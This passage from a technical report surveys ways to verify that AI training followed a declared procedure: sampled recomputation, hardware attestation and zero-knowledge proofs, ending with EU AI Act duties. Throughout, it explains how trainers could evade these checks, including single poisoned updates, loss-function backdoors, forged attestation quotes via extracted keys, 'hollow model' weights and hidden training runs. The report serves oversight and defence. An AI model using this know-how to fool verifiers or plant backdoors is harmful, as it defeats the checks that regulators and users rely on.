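The other systems have the same difficulty with a single change:

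| Published setting | Chance of checking one bad step or segment |
|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma: 1% of updates | 1% |
| Su and colleagues: 25 of 500 intervals | 5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: 10 segments | 1.5% to 12%, depending on the length of the run |
| Xia and colleagues: 12 of 100 steps, using scores | About 2% if the step looks ordinary, 67% if it looks suspicious |

The last row counts only the steps in the sample. The auditor also repeats some other steps to reach them, which raises the chances somewhat.

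OVIG's perfect detection rate therefore applies only to the intervals the committee opens. A provider who altered one interval would escape detection 95% of the time.

It is less clear how much damage one update can do. Seddik and colleagues used a single poisoned update to make a small model refuse many legitimate requests, but they measured the effect immediately afterwards, and further training might weaken it. An attacker could avoid this by poisoning one of the last updates, so a verifier should always repeat the end of the run as well as a random sample of the rest.

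Without repeating any training, the verifier can also compare hashes to check whether every update started where the previous one ended, whether all the listed batches belong to the declared data, and whether the released weights match the final entry. SciCheck, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, omits some of these comparisons, so a scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. The comparisons take little compute, but they don't show whether the trainer used the listed batches.

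Su and colleagues make up for the low chance of detection by requiring the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if the committee finds a bad interval. For their modelled run, they calculate that a deposit of about $493 is enough when the committee checks 5% of the intervals. This may deter a provider who wants to save on computing. But by their formula, the deposit has to rise by about $21 for each extra dollar that a successful attack is worth to the provider, assuming a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider. A backdoor worth $10 million to a hostile state would require a deposit of more than $200 million.

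### Checking part of every step

If the verifier has no information about which step is bad, repeating a third of the steps gives her a one-in-three chance of finding it. With about the same amount of computing, she could instead partially check every step. Seddik and colleagues propose such a check in *Pots* (Proof-of-Training-Steps), for a supervisor who audits a developer during the run.

The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer and runs the declared batch through the whole model, but updates only the last layer, which she compares with the trainer's. Training computes gradients from the last layer backward, so the last layer's update depends on the batch and the current weights but not on the gradients of earlier layers. The auditor can therefore skip most of the backward calculation. In the best case, the check took a third as long as the training step.

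Seddik and colleagues tested the check on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For three of them, the last layer showed a clear difference when a tenth of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, the last layer showed one only when half the batch was poisoned, but including a few more layers made the check more sensitive. The check also detected up to three hidden poisoned updates that the trainer made before the one it reported.

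The method works well only if the auditor checks each update separately. If she repeats several in a row, her earlier layers stay frozen while the trainer's change, so her last layers drift away from the trainer's even in an honest run. She also needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method doesn't suit LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged.

The auditor never compares the earlier layers, which is a bigger gap. A trainer could update the last layer honestly and edit the others, and the next check would start from the edited weights as if they were correct. Seddik and colleagues did not test edits of this kind. They tested poisoned batches and hidden updates, both of which also affect the last layer. To check the first layer's update, the auditor would have to backpropagate through the whole model, which takes about as much compute as the original training step.

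## Can the hardware vouch for the run?

A verifier who can't afford to repeat a run could instead rely on a signed statement from the chip that did the work. Many server processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, and sign a report about that program. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data. A verifier who accepts the report therefore has to trust the manufacturer, but not the company that runs the chip.

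### From launch to signature

Suppose a client wants a cloud company to carry out the toy run, with a starting weight of 0 and the data 4, 2, 6. With a TEE, the steps are:

1. The client sends the company a program that contains the halfway rule, along with a fresh random number called a challenge.
2. The company loads the program into a protected area. Before the program starts, the chip hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
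3. The program runs. The chip encrypts the program's memory and stops all other software, including the company's operating system, from reading or changing it.
4. The program hashes the starting weight, each number it reads and the final weight. It passes these hashes to the chip, together with the challenge.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, its firmware version and everything the program passed on. The signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer.
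6. The client checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program she sent. She also looks for her challenge, which shows that nobody is reusing an old report.

This process is called attestation, and Intel calls the signed report a quote.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had little memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so ordinary training software can run in them almost unchanged. But the verifier has to trust more code. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system can alter programs after the chip has measured them.

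### What the signature covers

A quote can cover every part of a training run, but the chip supplies only some of this information itself:

| Part of the run | How the quote covers it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The chip hashes it before it starts | The code may contain a backdoor |
| Environment | The chip reports its firmware, and the GPU signs a report of its own | A chip may be faulty |
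| Data | The program has to hash each item as it reads it | The data may contain poison |
| Updates | The quote doesn't list them, but isolation stops other software from changing them | Somebody may alter a checkpoint stored outside the protected area |
| Final weights | The program has to hash them before they leave the protected area | The hash doesn't show whether the model is safe |

Without the hashes from the program, a quote provides little information about the run. The halfway program has the same measurement whether it reads 4, 2, 6 and ends at 4, or reads 4, 2, 100 and ends at 51. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to earlier systems that measured only the code at launch. An auditor would have to repeat the training to connect such a measurement to the finished model.

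The measurement can also leave out settings. If the operator passes the learning rate as a command-line option, the same measured program can run with a rate of 1 instead of 0.5 and end at 6. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits found that gaps like this were a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's design for private AI processing.

Isolation doesn't prevent hardware errors. One of the faulty machines in Ma and colleagues' experiments could have run the right code on the right data but computed the wrong weights and signed a valid quote for them. Repeating the run exactly on a healthy machine would reveal the error.

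Long runs also stop and restart. Open-1B's run had seven segments, so an attested version would have needed at least seven quotes. The verifier would also have to check that each segment resumed from the checkpoint the previous one saved, because someone could edit a checkpoint on disk between two correctly attested segments.

### Tying the data and weights to the job

In 2024 the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated a simple way to link a fine-tuned model to its inputs. Their system, AICert, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that the machine stores hashes of its firmware and system files in the TPM when it starts. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the final weights, and the TPM certifies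 the whole set.

A TPM doesn't isolate a running job or encrypt its memory, so the certificate is reliable only if the measured software keeps everyone else out. The demonstration worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still listed AICert as under development in August 2025 and advised against using it in production.

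Matching hashes don't show whether the declared data is harmless. Aguirre and Millet are therefore wrong to write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the project had not yet addressed poisoned data.

Laminator, another early system, ran the whole job inside an SGX enclave and signed hashes of its inputs and outputs. This worked for classifiers on CPUs, but training a language model requires GPUs, and the dataset often doesn't fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models, using a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode.

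In PAL\*M, a large dataset stays on a disk that the operator controls. If the program hashed the dataset once at the start, the operator could replace items before training reached them. The program therefore hashes each item as it loads it for training. Training usually reads items in random order, so PAL\*M combines their hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order:

dataset hash = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

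Here h turns an item and its position in the dataset into a large number, and q is a very large prime. As a small example, suppose that h gives 3, 5 and 8 for the data 4, 2 and 6, and that q is 11. The product is 120, which leaves a remainder of 10 regardless of the order of multiplication. If the operator replaces the 6 with an item for which h gives 7, the remainder changes to 6. Because h also depends on position, the check can detect a disk that returns the third item when the program requests the first.

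The dataset hash doesn't depend on the order of the data, so the verifier also needs the random seed, which the trainer can include among the settings that the program hashes.

With the data on disk, training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 took 425 minutes instead of 401. For LoRA fine-tuning of three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the overhead was at most 2.3%. Preparing a dataset had a much larger overhead, taking 379 seconds instead of 236, because hashing an item takes a similar time however little work the program does on it. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per item during GPT-2's training. At that rate, Open-1B's roughly 98 million windows of text would need about 66 hours of processor time, which the trainer could divide among many cores. These figures exclude the overhead of TDX and the GPU's confidential mode, because the comparison runs used them too.

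Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program for analysing security protocols to prove that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine can't forge a valid quote. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and keeps its keys secret, and they explicitly exclude physical attacks.

### Leaving fewer secrets to steal

A TEE normally protects both integrity and secrecy, but losing secrecy can also destroy integrity. Programs can leak secrets through side channels, such as the timing of their calculations or the pattern of their memory accesses. An attacker who obtains an attestation key this way can sign any report. Guo and colleagues therefore propose an "exclave", which stops outsiders from changing a program but doesn't try to hide its data. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor.

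VerifiableFL is designed for federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. Each organization trains on its own data and sends the result to a coordinator, which combines the results and sends back a new model. A hospital, for example, could cheat by skipping an agreed step that removes personal information from its data. In VerifiableFL, an exclave signs a record of each task with hashes of the code, inputs and outputs, and an auditor checks that the outputs of one task match the inputs of the next. If the hospital skips the removal step, its training data won't match the output of any removal task.

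In tests with up to four participants and models of up to 124 million parameters, the protection slowed training by less than 12%. Auditing simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds.

However, real exclaves need changes to AMD's firmware, which Guo and colleagues couldn't make. Their prototype instead uses a TPM simulated in software inside the protected virtual machine, so it still keeps a signing key there. Even a real exclave would depend on the key in the security processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret that an older generation of AMD chips uses to derive such keys.

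### Enclaves that check a GPU's work

Before GPUs had their own TEEs, a trainer could protect only the part of the job that ran on the main processor. GOAT, which Asvadishirehjini and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets an unprotected GPU compute the gradients, while an SGX enclave chooses the batches, supplies the random numbers and updates the weights. The enclave also checks a random sample of the GPU's calculations by repeating them. In their tests, GOAT was 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the enclave.

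Random checks usually miss a single bad update, so GOAT limits the damage one update can do. The enclave clips each gradient to a narrow range. If it clipped the toy run's gradients to between −1 and 1, an update could move the weight by at most 0.5. An attacker who wanted to push the weight from 4 to 10 would then need at least 12 bad updates. An enclave that checked 10% of updates would have a 72% chance of catching at least one of those 12.

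Clipping also changes honest training. With the same limit, the data 4, 2, 6 would move the toy weight only to 1.5. The specification therefore has to include clipping, and the run may need more updates. Small image classifiers could still reach 95% accuracy on traffic signs under very tight limits, but it is unclear whether a large language model would train well under them.

GOAT can also check matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, without repeating them in full. When the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the enclave picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes a few million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong result has a small chance of passing, which the enclave can reduce by repeating the test with new random vectors.

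AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, applies sampled recomputation to models too large for an enclave. It is for clients who fine-tune a company's proprietary model and aren't allowed to see the weights. The company trains on ordinary GPUs. An enclave on its premises later repeats parts of the run, and the client learns only whether those parts were correct.

The enclave in the tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, so AFTUNE divides training into blocks, such as four layers over eight updates. During training, the company saves and hashes the values that enter and leave each block. The client chooses some blocks, and the enclave repeats their calculations and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences.

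For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this record-keeping made full fine-tuning 14% to 36% slower. Checking a block took 21 to 84 seconds. Storage is a bigger problem, because the company had to keep 131 to 315 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples until the client finished checking. The company can keep only the hashes instead, but then it has to repeat the training if the client asks for a check. Running everything in an enclave would be far slower. Even a small image model took 31 times as long to train that way.

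*Trusting What You Cannot See* claims that the client only needs to check the blocks that receive the model's input to catch poisoning and backdoors. Checking those blocks would reveal a swapped batch. But a backdoor in the loss code, like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, enters at the model's output. The early layers would correctly process the false gradients they received, so their blocks would pass the check. A client should therefore also check the last layers and the loss, and sample the layers in between in case somebody has edited their weights.

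### Training on protected GPUs

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can run in a confidential mode and sign their own reports. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested this mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs and a processor with Intel's TDX. It slowed the training of two models, with about 41 and 43 billion parameters, by 10% to 13%. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting data sent between the GPUs. Exact repetition slowed the training of Open-1B much more.

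Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds. They also found that confidential mode disables some profiling tools and precise timers to prevent leaks, which may make it harder for engineers to work out why a run is slow.

The main gap is in training across several servers. Open-1B used six, and the largest models need many more. Asad and Grunseid explain that protecting traffic between servers is harder, but they didn't measure it. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single GPU. They suggest that each machine could sign for its share of the data and the verifier could combine the hashes, but they leave the problem of corrupted machines to future work.

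A protected GPU's security also depends on the processor next to it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia's design inherits the security assumptions of the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Attacks on the attestation keys

In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on server TEEs, including WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the memory, but writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can learn secrets from the repetitions.

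*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that equipment costing less than $1,000 was enough to extract attestation keys from Intel machines with up-to-date security. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid quote for a program that never ran in a TEE. The researchers also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They ran GPU programs without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

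The manufacturers don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, states that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its TEEs are meant to prevent. AMD takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. A software update wouldn't be enough, because the encryption circuits themselves have to change, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

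Intel's position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring when the trainer owns the machine, because the verifier distrusts the trainer, who can open the server. If a dishonest trainer has extracted a key, a quote is no better evidence than a record signed by the trainer's own software.

The same attack defeats GOAT and AFTUNE if their enclaves are on the trainer's premises. The trainer could forge an enclave's report that it repeated a block and found no errors. An enclave in a building that somebody else guards would be safer.

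Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some services are adopting. A service can check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular processors it knows to be in a safe place. Both rely on guards, locks and the honesty of whoever runs the building, which attestation was supposed to make less important.

### Whom attestation still stops

Attestation is good evidence against tampering by attackers who can reach the machine only through software, including hackers, other customers of the same cloud company, and employees with administrator rights but no access to the server room. In the ByteDance case, the alleged changes to the data-loading code and the text encoder would have produced the wrong hashes if a quote had covered both. This protection fails if the saboteur can also approve the code that the verifier expects.

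Hardware evidence is also fairly good when a dishonest trainer rents the machines, because a company that fine-tunes models on a large cloud provider's servers can't easily attach a device to the servers' memory. The verifier then has to trust that the cloud provider guards its buildings and isn't helping the trainer. Cameras and locked cages can deter a single corrupt technician, but they do little if the provider itself is dishonest.

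When the trainer owns the data centre, an attestation quote is weak evidence unless an outsider controls access to the machines. This matters for the largest runs, because companies such as Google and Meta have their own data centres.

A state is even harder to guard against. Gloria Z points out that a government might pressure a chip manufacturer, and that anyone who can certify attestation keys can forge quotes without touching a server. Parties to an international agreement are therefore unlikely to rely only on manufacturers based in one country. Gloria Z recommends open chip designs that all sides can inspect, but inspecting a design wouldn't reveal who else has a copy of the manufacturer's keys.

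A verifier in this position should check the quote's claim by repeating randomly chosen updates on her own hardware. A forged quote can't affect the weights she computes, so it can't hide a false update that she repeats.

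## Can correct training be proved without revealing data or weights?

A verifier who repeats updates has to see the data and the weights, and one who relies on a chip's signature has to trust the manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof would require neither. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of training as a way to show that a trainer correctly trained a model on a committed dataset while revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset. Researchers have built such proofs for single fine-tuning steps of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but proving a step takes on the order of 1,000 times as long as computing it.

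### What the trainer proves

The trainer publishes commitments to the starting weights, the dataset and the final weights, and both sides agree on the training rule f. The trainer then proves this statement:

"I know data, starting weights and intermediate states that match the commitments, satisfy S(i) = f(S(i−1), b(i)) for every update, and end at the committed final weights."

In the toy run, the verifier would see the halfway rule and some commitments, but not the numbers 4, 2, 6 or any of the weights.

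A proof system needs three properties, which *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines for fine-tuning. An honest trainer can convince the verifier (completeness), a dishonest one has almost no chance of doing so (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement being proved is true (zero knowledge). Soundness applies to the whole statement, so one false update among 80,957 would make the proof fail, whereas random checks would probably miss it.

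### Checking an equation without seeing the numbers

The halfway rule can be written as 2w′ = w + d, where w′ is the new weight. To let a verifier check such equations, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, use Pedersen commitments. The trainer commits to a number x by picking a random number r and publishing

C = gˣ · hʳ mod p

where g, h and p are public. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. With p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the first toy update could look like this:

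| Secret number | Secret r | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 5 | 13 |
| d = 4 | 2 | 6 |
| w′ = 2 | 3 | 16 |

The trainer also reveals 5 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 1. The verifier compares 13 × 6 with 16² × 3¹. Both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, so the equation holds. If the trainer had committed to a new weight of 5 with the same r, the second product would leave a remainder of 1 and the check would fail. With numbers this small, a cheat could search for false values that pass. Real systems do the equivalent with numbers of about 77 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find such values at that size.

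Training also multiplies secret numbers by each other, mostly in long sums of products. The sumcheck protocol handles these. Suppose the trainer claims that 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 and all four inputs are secret:

1. The trainer draws a line through each pair of inputs: a(t) = 3 + 2t, which is 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1, and b(t) = 2 + 2t, which is 2 and then 4.
2. The trainer sends their product, g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
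3. The verifier picks a random t, such as 7, and computes g(7) = 272.
4. The trainer uses the commitments to show that a(7) × b(7) = 17 × 16 = 272.

A trainer who claimed 27 would have to send a different g, and two different curves of this type agree at no more than two values of t. The verifier picks t from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so she would almost certainly catch the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds. The zero-knowledge version also hides g and the values 17 and 16.

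### Why rounding and non-linear functions cost so much

These equations use exact whole numbers, but training involves constant rounding. Suppose the toy weight has to be a whole number. A weight of 3 and the number 4 give 3.5, which rounds down to 3. The equation becomes

3 + 4 = 2 × 3 + r

with a remainder r = 1. If r could be anything, the trainer could claim a new weight of 50 by writing 3 + 4 = 2 × 50 − 93. A second equation, r(r − 1) = 0, prevents this by forcing r to be 0 or 1. Real systems round off many binary digits at a time, so in zkDL the trainer commits to every digit and proves that each one is 0 or 1.

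The same digits help with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One digit, s, records whether the input z is negative, and the output is (1 − s)z. Earlier systems replaced ReLU with a function that is easier to prove, such as squaring, but that changes the model.

Language models also compute exponentials, which Liao and colleagues handle with lookup tables. The trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. A single table covering every possible input would be enormous, so they split the input into parts and use a smaller table for each. For example, e⁻²³ equals e⁻²⁰ × e⁻³, so two tables of ten entries each, one for the tens and one for the units, cover a hundred inputs. Their system uses five tables of 65,536 entries.

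The trainer must therefore commit to far more than the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review that includes its own measurements, reports that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. The arithmetic is also slower, because many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers.

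### Many updates, one proof

A verifier can check many equations at once by combining them at random. For the toy run, define

- e₁ = 2w₁ − w₀ − d₁
- e₂ = 2w₂ − w₁ − d₂
- e₃ = 2w₃ − w₂ − d₃

In an honest run, e₁, e₂ and e₃ are all zero. The verifier picks a random number ρ and checks that e₁ + ρe₂ + ρ²e₃ = 0. If the trainer had written 5 for the last weight, e₃ would be 2 and the total would be 2ρ², which is zero only if ρ is zero. The commitment to w₁ appears in the first two equations, so nobody can change w₁ between those updates.

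zkDL combines layers and training steps in this way. By the time the trainer starts the proof, all the states exist, so the program doesn't have to follow the order of training. The proof also grows much more slowly than the number of steps.

Another method has the trainer prove that earlier proofs are valid, which is possible because checking a proof is itself a calculation. The proof for the second update can include the statement "the proof for the first update is valid", and so on to the end of the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses this method to combine the step proofs into one for each pass through the data, and then into one for the whole run. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

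### Measured costs

Early systems, such as Kaizen (2024), proved the training of image classifiers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites Kaizen's proving time. Later systems proved LoRA fine-tuning, which suits proofs because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. Liao and colleagues published one such system in 2026 under a new name, VeriLoRA.

| System | Model | Time to prove one update |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
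| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | LoRA, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | LoRA, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

The hardware, batch sizes and level of security differ, so the table is not a ranking of the systems. The times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning are especially hard to interpret because no model size is given. VeriLoRA's times are for an update on a single example and exclude the 3 to 9 minutes needed to compute the commitments, which take up 136 to 233 megabytes.

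Xia and colleagues, including Wang, one of VeriLoRA's developers, ran VeriLoRA themselves. Proving a step of a 7-billion-parameter model took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text and 253 seconds with 2,048. They reported a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,000 times. The upper figure looks too high. Even at peak speed, their A100 GPU would need about 0.18 seconds for an ordinary step on 2,048 tokens, so the proof took at most about 1,400 times as long. This is close to the factor of 1,000 that they cite from VeriLoRA's developers.

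Checking was also slower than the developers had reported, taking 12 to 47 seconds instead of 2 to 4. A verifier with the data, the weights and the same GPU could repeat the training step much faster. Until somebody folds the step proofs into one, VeriLoRA therefore keeps the data and weights secret but doesn't save the verifier any computing.

With a 1,000-fold slowdown, proving an entire pretraining run is impractical. Ordinary PyTorch could have trained Open-1B in about four days on 48 GPUs, so proving every update would take the same GPUs about 11 years. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has measured the slowdown for training all of a language model's weights.

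Faster chips will help less than one might expect, because no single operation takes up most of the proving time. In VeriLoRA, proving facts about the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while similar work on the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds as the text got longer. Xia and colleagues think a bigger gain could come from training models with whole-number arithmetic. The GPU would then produce the values for the proof as it trained, so the trainer wouldn't have to recompute them.

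### Proving a property of the result

A trainer can avoid most of this computation by proving less. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to a checkpoint and proves that the checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation needed doesn't depend on how many updates the training took. According to Xia and colleagues, proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

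Such a proof is useful to someone who wants to know whether a secret model performs as advertised. But it is weak evidence of integrity, because different data can lead to the same result, and a model with a backdoor would pass if the auditor's inputs didn't contain its trigger.

Other systems prove one property of every training step. VeriDP proves that the trainer limited each example's influence on the update and added the declared amount of random noise. These two measures protect the privacy of the people in the data. VeriDP has worked on models with up to 11 million parameters.

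### A proposal for the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that the high cost comes from how researchers have built these proofs and is not a fundamental limit. Their paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposes a design for models like Llama 3.1 405B and estimates that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

Under this design, the trainer commits to the model's description, starting weights and data before the run. At every step, the trainer also commits to six sets of intermediate values per layer. A device on the cables between the machines independently hashes the traffic, so the trainer can't invent a run. During or after training, the auditor picks a step and a calculation within it. The trainer repeats that calculation on ordinary GPUs and proves that randomly chosen entries of the result are correct.

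The estimate is low mainly because the auditor samples twice, first choosing which steps to check and then which entries. Checking 4,605 entries of a matrix almost certainly reveals a change to at least 1% of the matrix. But the suggested audit of a 100,000-step run includes only about 10,600 challenges, most of which cover a single operation. If the auditor picks steps at random, a particular bad step has about a 10% chance of being challenged at all. By the paper's figures, proving one step in full would cost about $14,000, so proving the whole run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed training budget.

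The design is better suited to catching large violations, such as a developer secretly exceeding a legal limit on computing. If a developer used twice the declared amount of data, seven random checks of the input would have a 99% chance of revealing it.

Much of the estimate is also untested, because the speed of the proof program and the number of equations per multiplication are assumptions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did measure the overhead of making training repeatable on the same hardware, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The researchers call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. They still expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years. The design does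 not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, is more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs. Its *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors repeating sampled calculations on isolated machines, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for when the technology matures.

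### From the model to its answers

Most users never receive the weights. They send a question to a company's servers and have to trust that the model they asked for produced the answer. A provider could prove that it trained a model correctly and then answer with a cheaper one, or an insider could swap the weights on the servers.

To close this gap, the provider can prove that an answer came from committed weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, participants thought current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running. Such a proof would let users check whether the model answering them is the one outsiders tested. The report adds that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can trace them to their source.

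Proving a model's answer is easier than proving a training update because there is no backward pass, but it can still be slow. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2026 the company Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, with proofs of 4 to 8 megabytes. Xia and colleagues, who list both results, note that the second comes from a vendor's blog post.

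Sampling also makes these proofs faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the intermediate values behind an answer and reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through them. This cut the time from minutes to milliseconds for Llama-2-7B and an image classifier. As with sampled training steps, a small deviation can go undetected.

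Even a full proof that an answer came from the committed weights can mislead users who know nothing about those weights. Xia and colleagues describe a "hollow model" attack, in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture and number of parameters but picks weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is valid because the provider did use those weights. A proof of training would stop this attack if its commitment to the final weights had to match the commitment in the proof of the answer.

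### Hidden data, wrong equations and undisclosed runs

A valid proof doesn't show whether the committed data was acceptable, and secrecy makes this harder to check because outsiders can't search the data for poison. Similarly, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptography can show that data came from a particular website, but not that the data is correct.

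The trainer can prove further facts about the hidden data. For example, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of it. This works for content the classifier recognizes, but it would do little against 250 poisoned documents that look harmless to the classifier, since they would hardly change the flagged share.

The equations may also not match the real training code. Existing systems prove calculations that use whole or fixed-point numbers, while GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers. If a developer trains the usual way and then proves a fixed-point version, the two runs will end at different weights. The developer therefore has to release the weights from the proved version, and the resulting model may be slightly worse. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the approximations raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

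Programmers can also make mistakes in the equations. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM and found that it still accepted a proof after they changed the weights, because the code had not tied them to the claim. If somebody hides a backdoor in the loss function before the trainer turns it into equations, the proof will confirm that the trainer followed the malicious rule exactly.

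Outsiders need to read the rule to look for such problems. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would hide the model's description from the auditor and publish only its hash. That protects the developer, but someone the auditor trusts would then have to inspect the description.

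A proof that one training run was done correctly doesn't rule out other runs. A company could try several runs and prove only the one with the best result. It could also prove the training of a harmless model while secretly training another model on different machines.

Finding an undisclosed run requires evidence about the computers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data centre's work splits into separate compartments. Its premise is that answering users' questions naturally splits up, while training a frontier model can't. An inspector could then confirm that no frontier model was being trained without seeing what the machines were working on, but only in data centres she knew about.

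## What do laws, standards and agreements require?

Developers have little reason to open their training records to outsiders unless a law, contract or treaty requires it. So far, European law and American guidance mostly call for written descriptions of the training and measures to protect it, and neither calls for evidence that each update followed the declared procedure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. A 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main high-risk rules. The duties now look like this:

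| Duty | Applies from | What the provider has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | A written description |
| Cybersecurity of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Protective measures |
| Documentation of high-risk systems (Article 11) | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | A written description |
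| Logging in high-risk systems (Article 12) | Same as above | Automatic logs |
| Protection of high-risk systems against poisoning (Article 15) | Same as above | Protective measures |

The provider is the company that puts the model or system on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document the development process and give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. *Annex XI* of the Act sets the minimum content, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, covers the main items, including how the provider obtained and selected the data, how much computing it used and how long training took.

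A company that sold the toy model could comply with Annex XI by writing that it bought three numbers from a supplier and moved the weight halfway toward each. It would not have to list 4, 2 and 6, their order, or the weight after each update, and it would not have to provide a signature or a hash.

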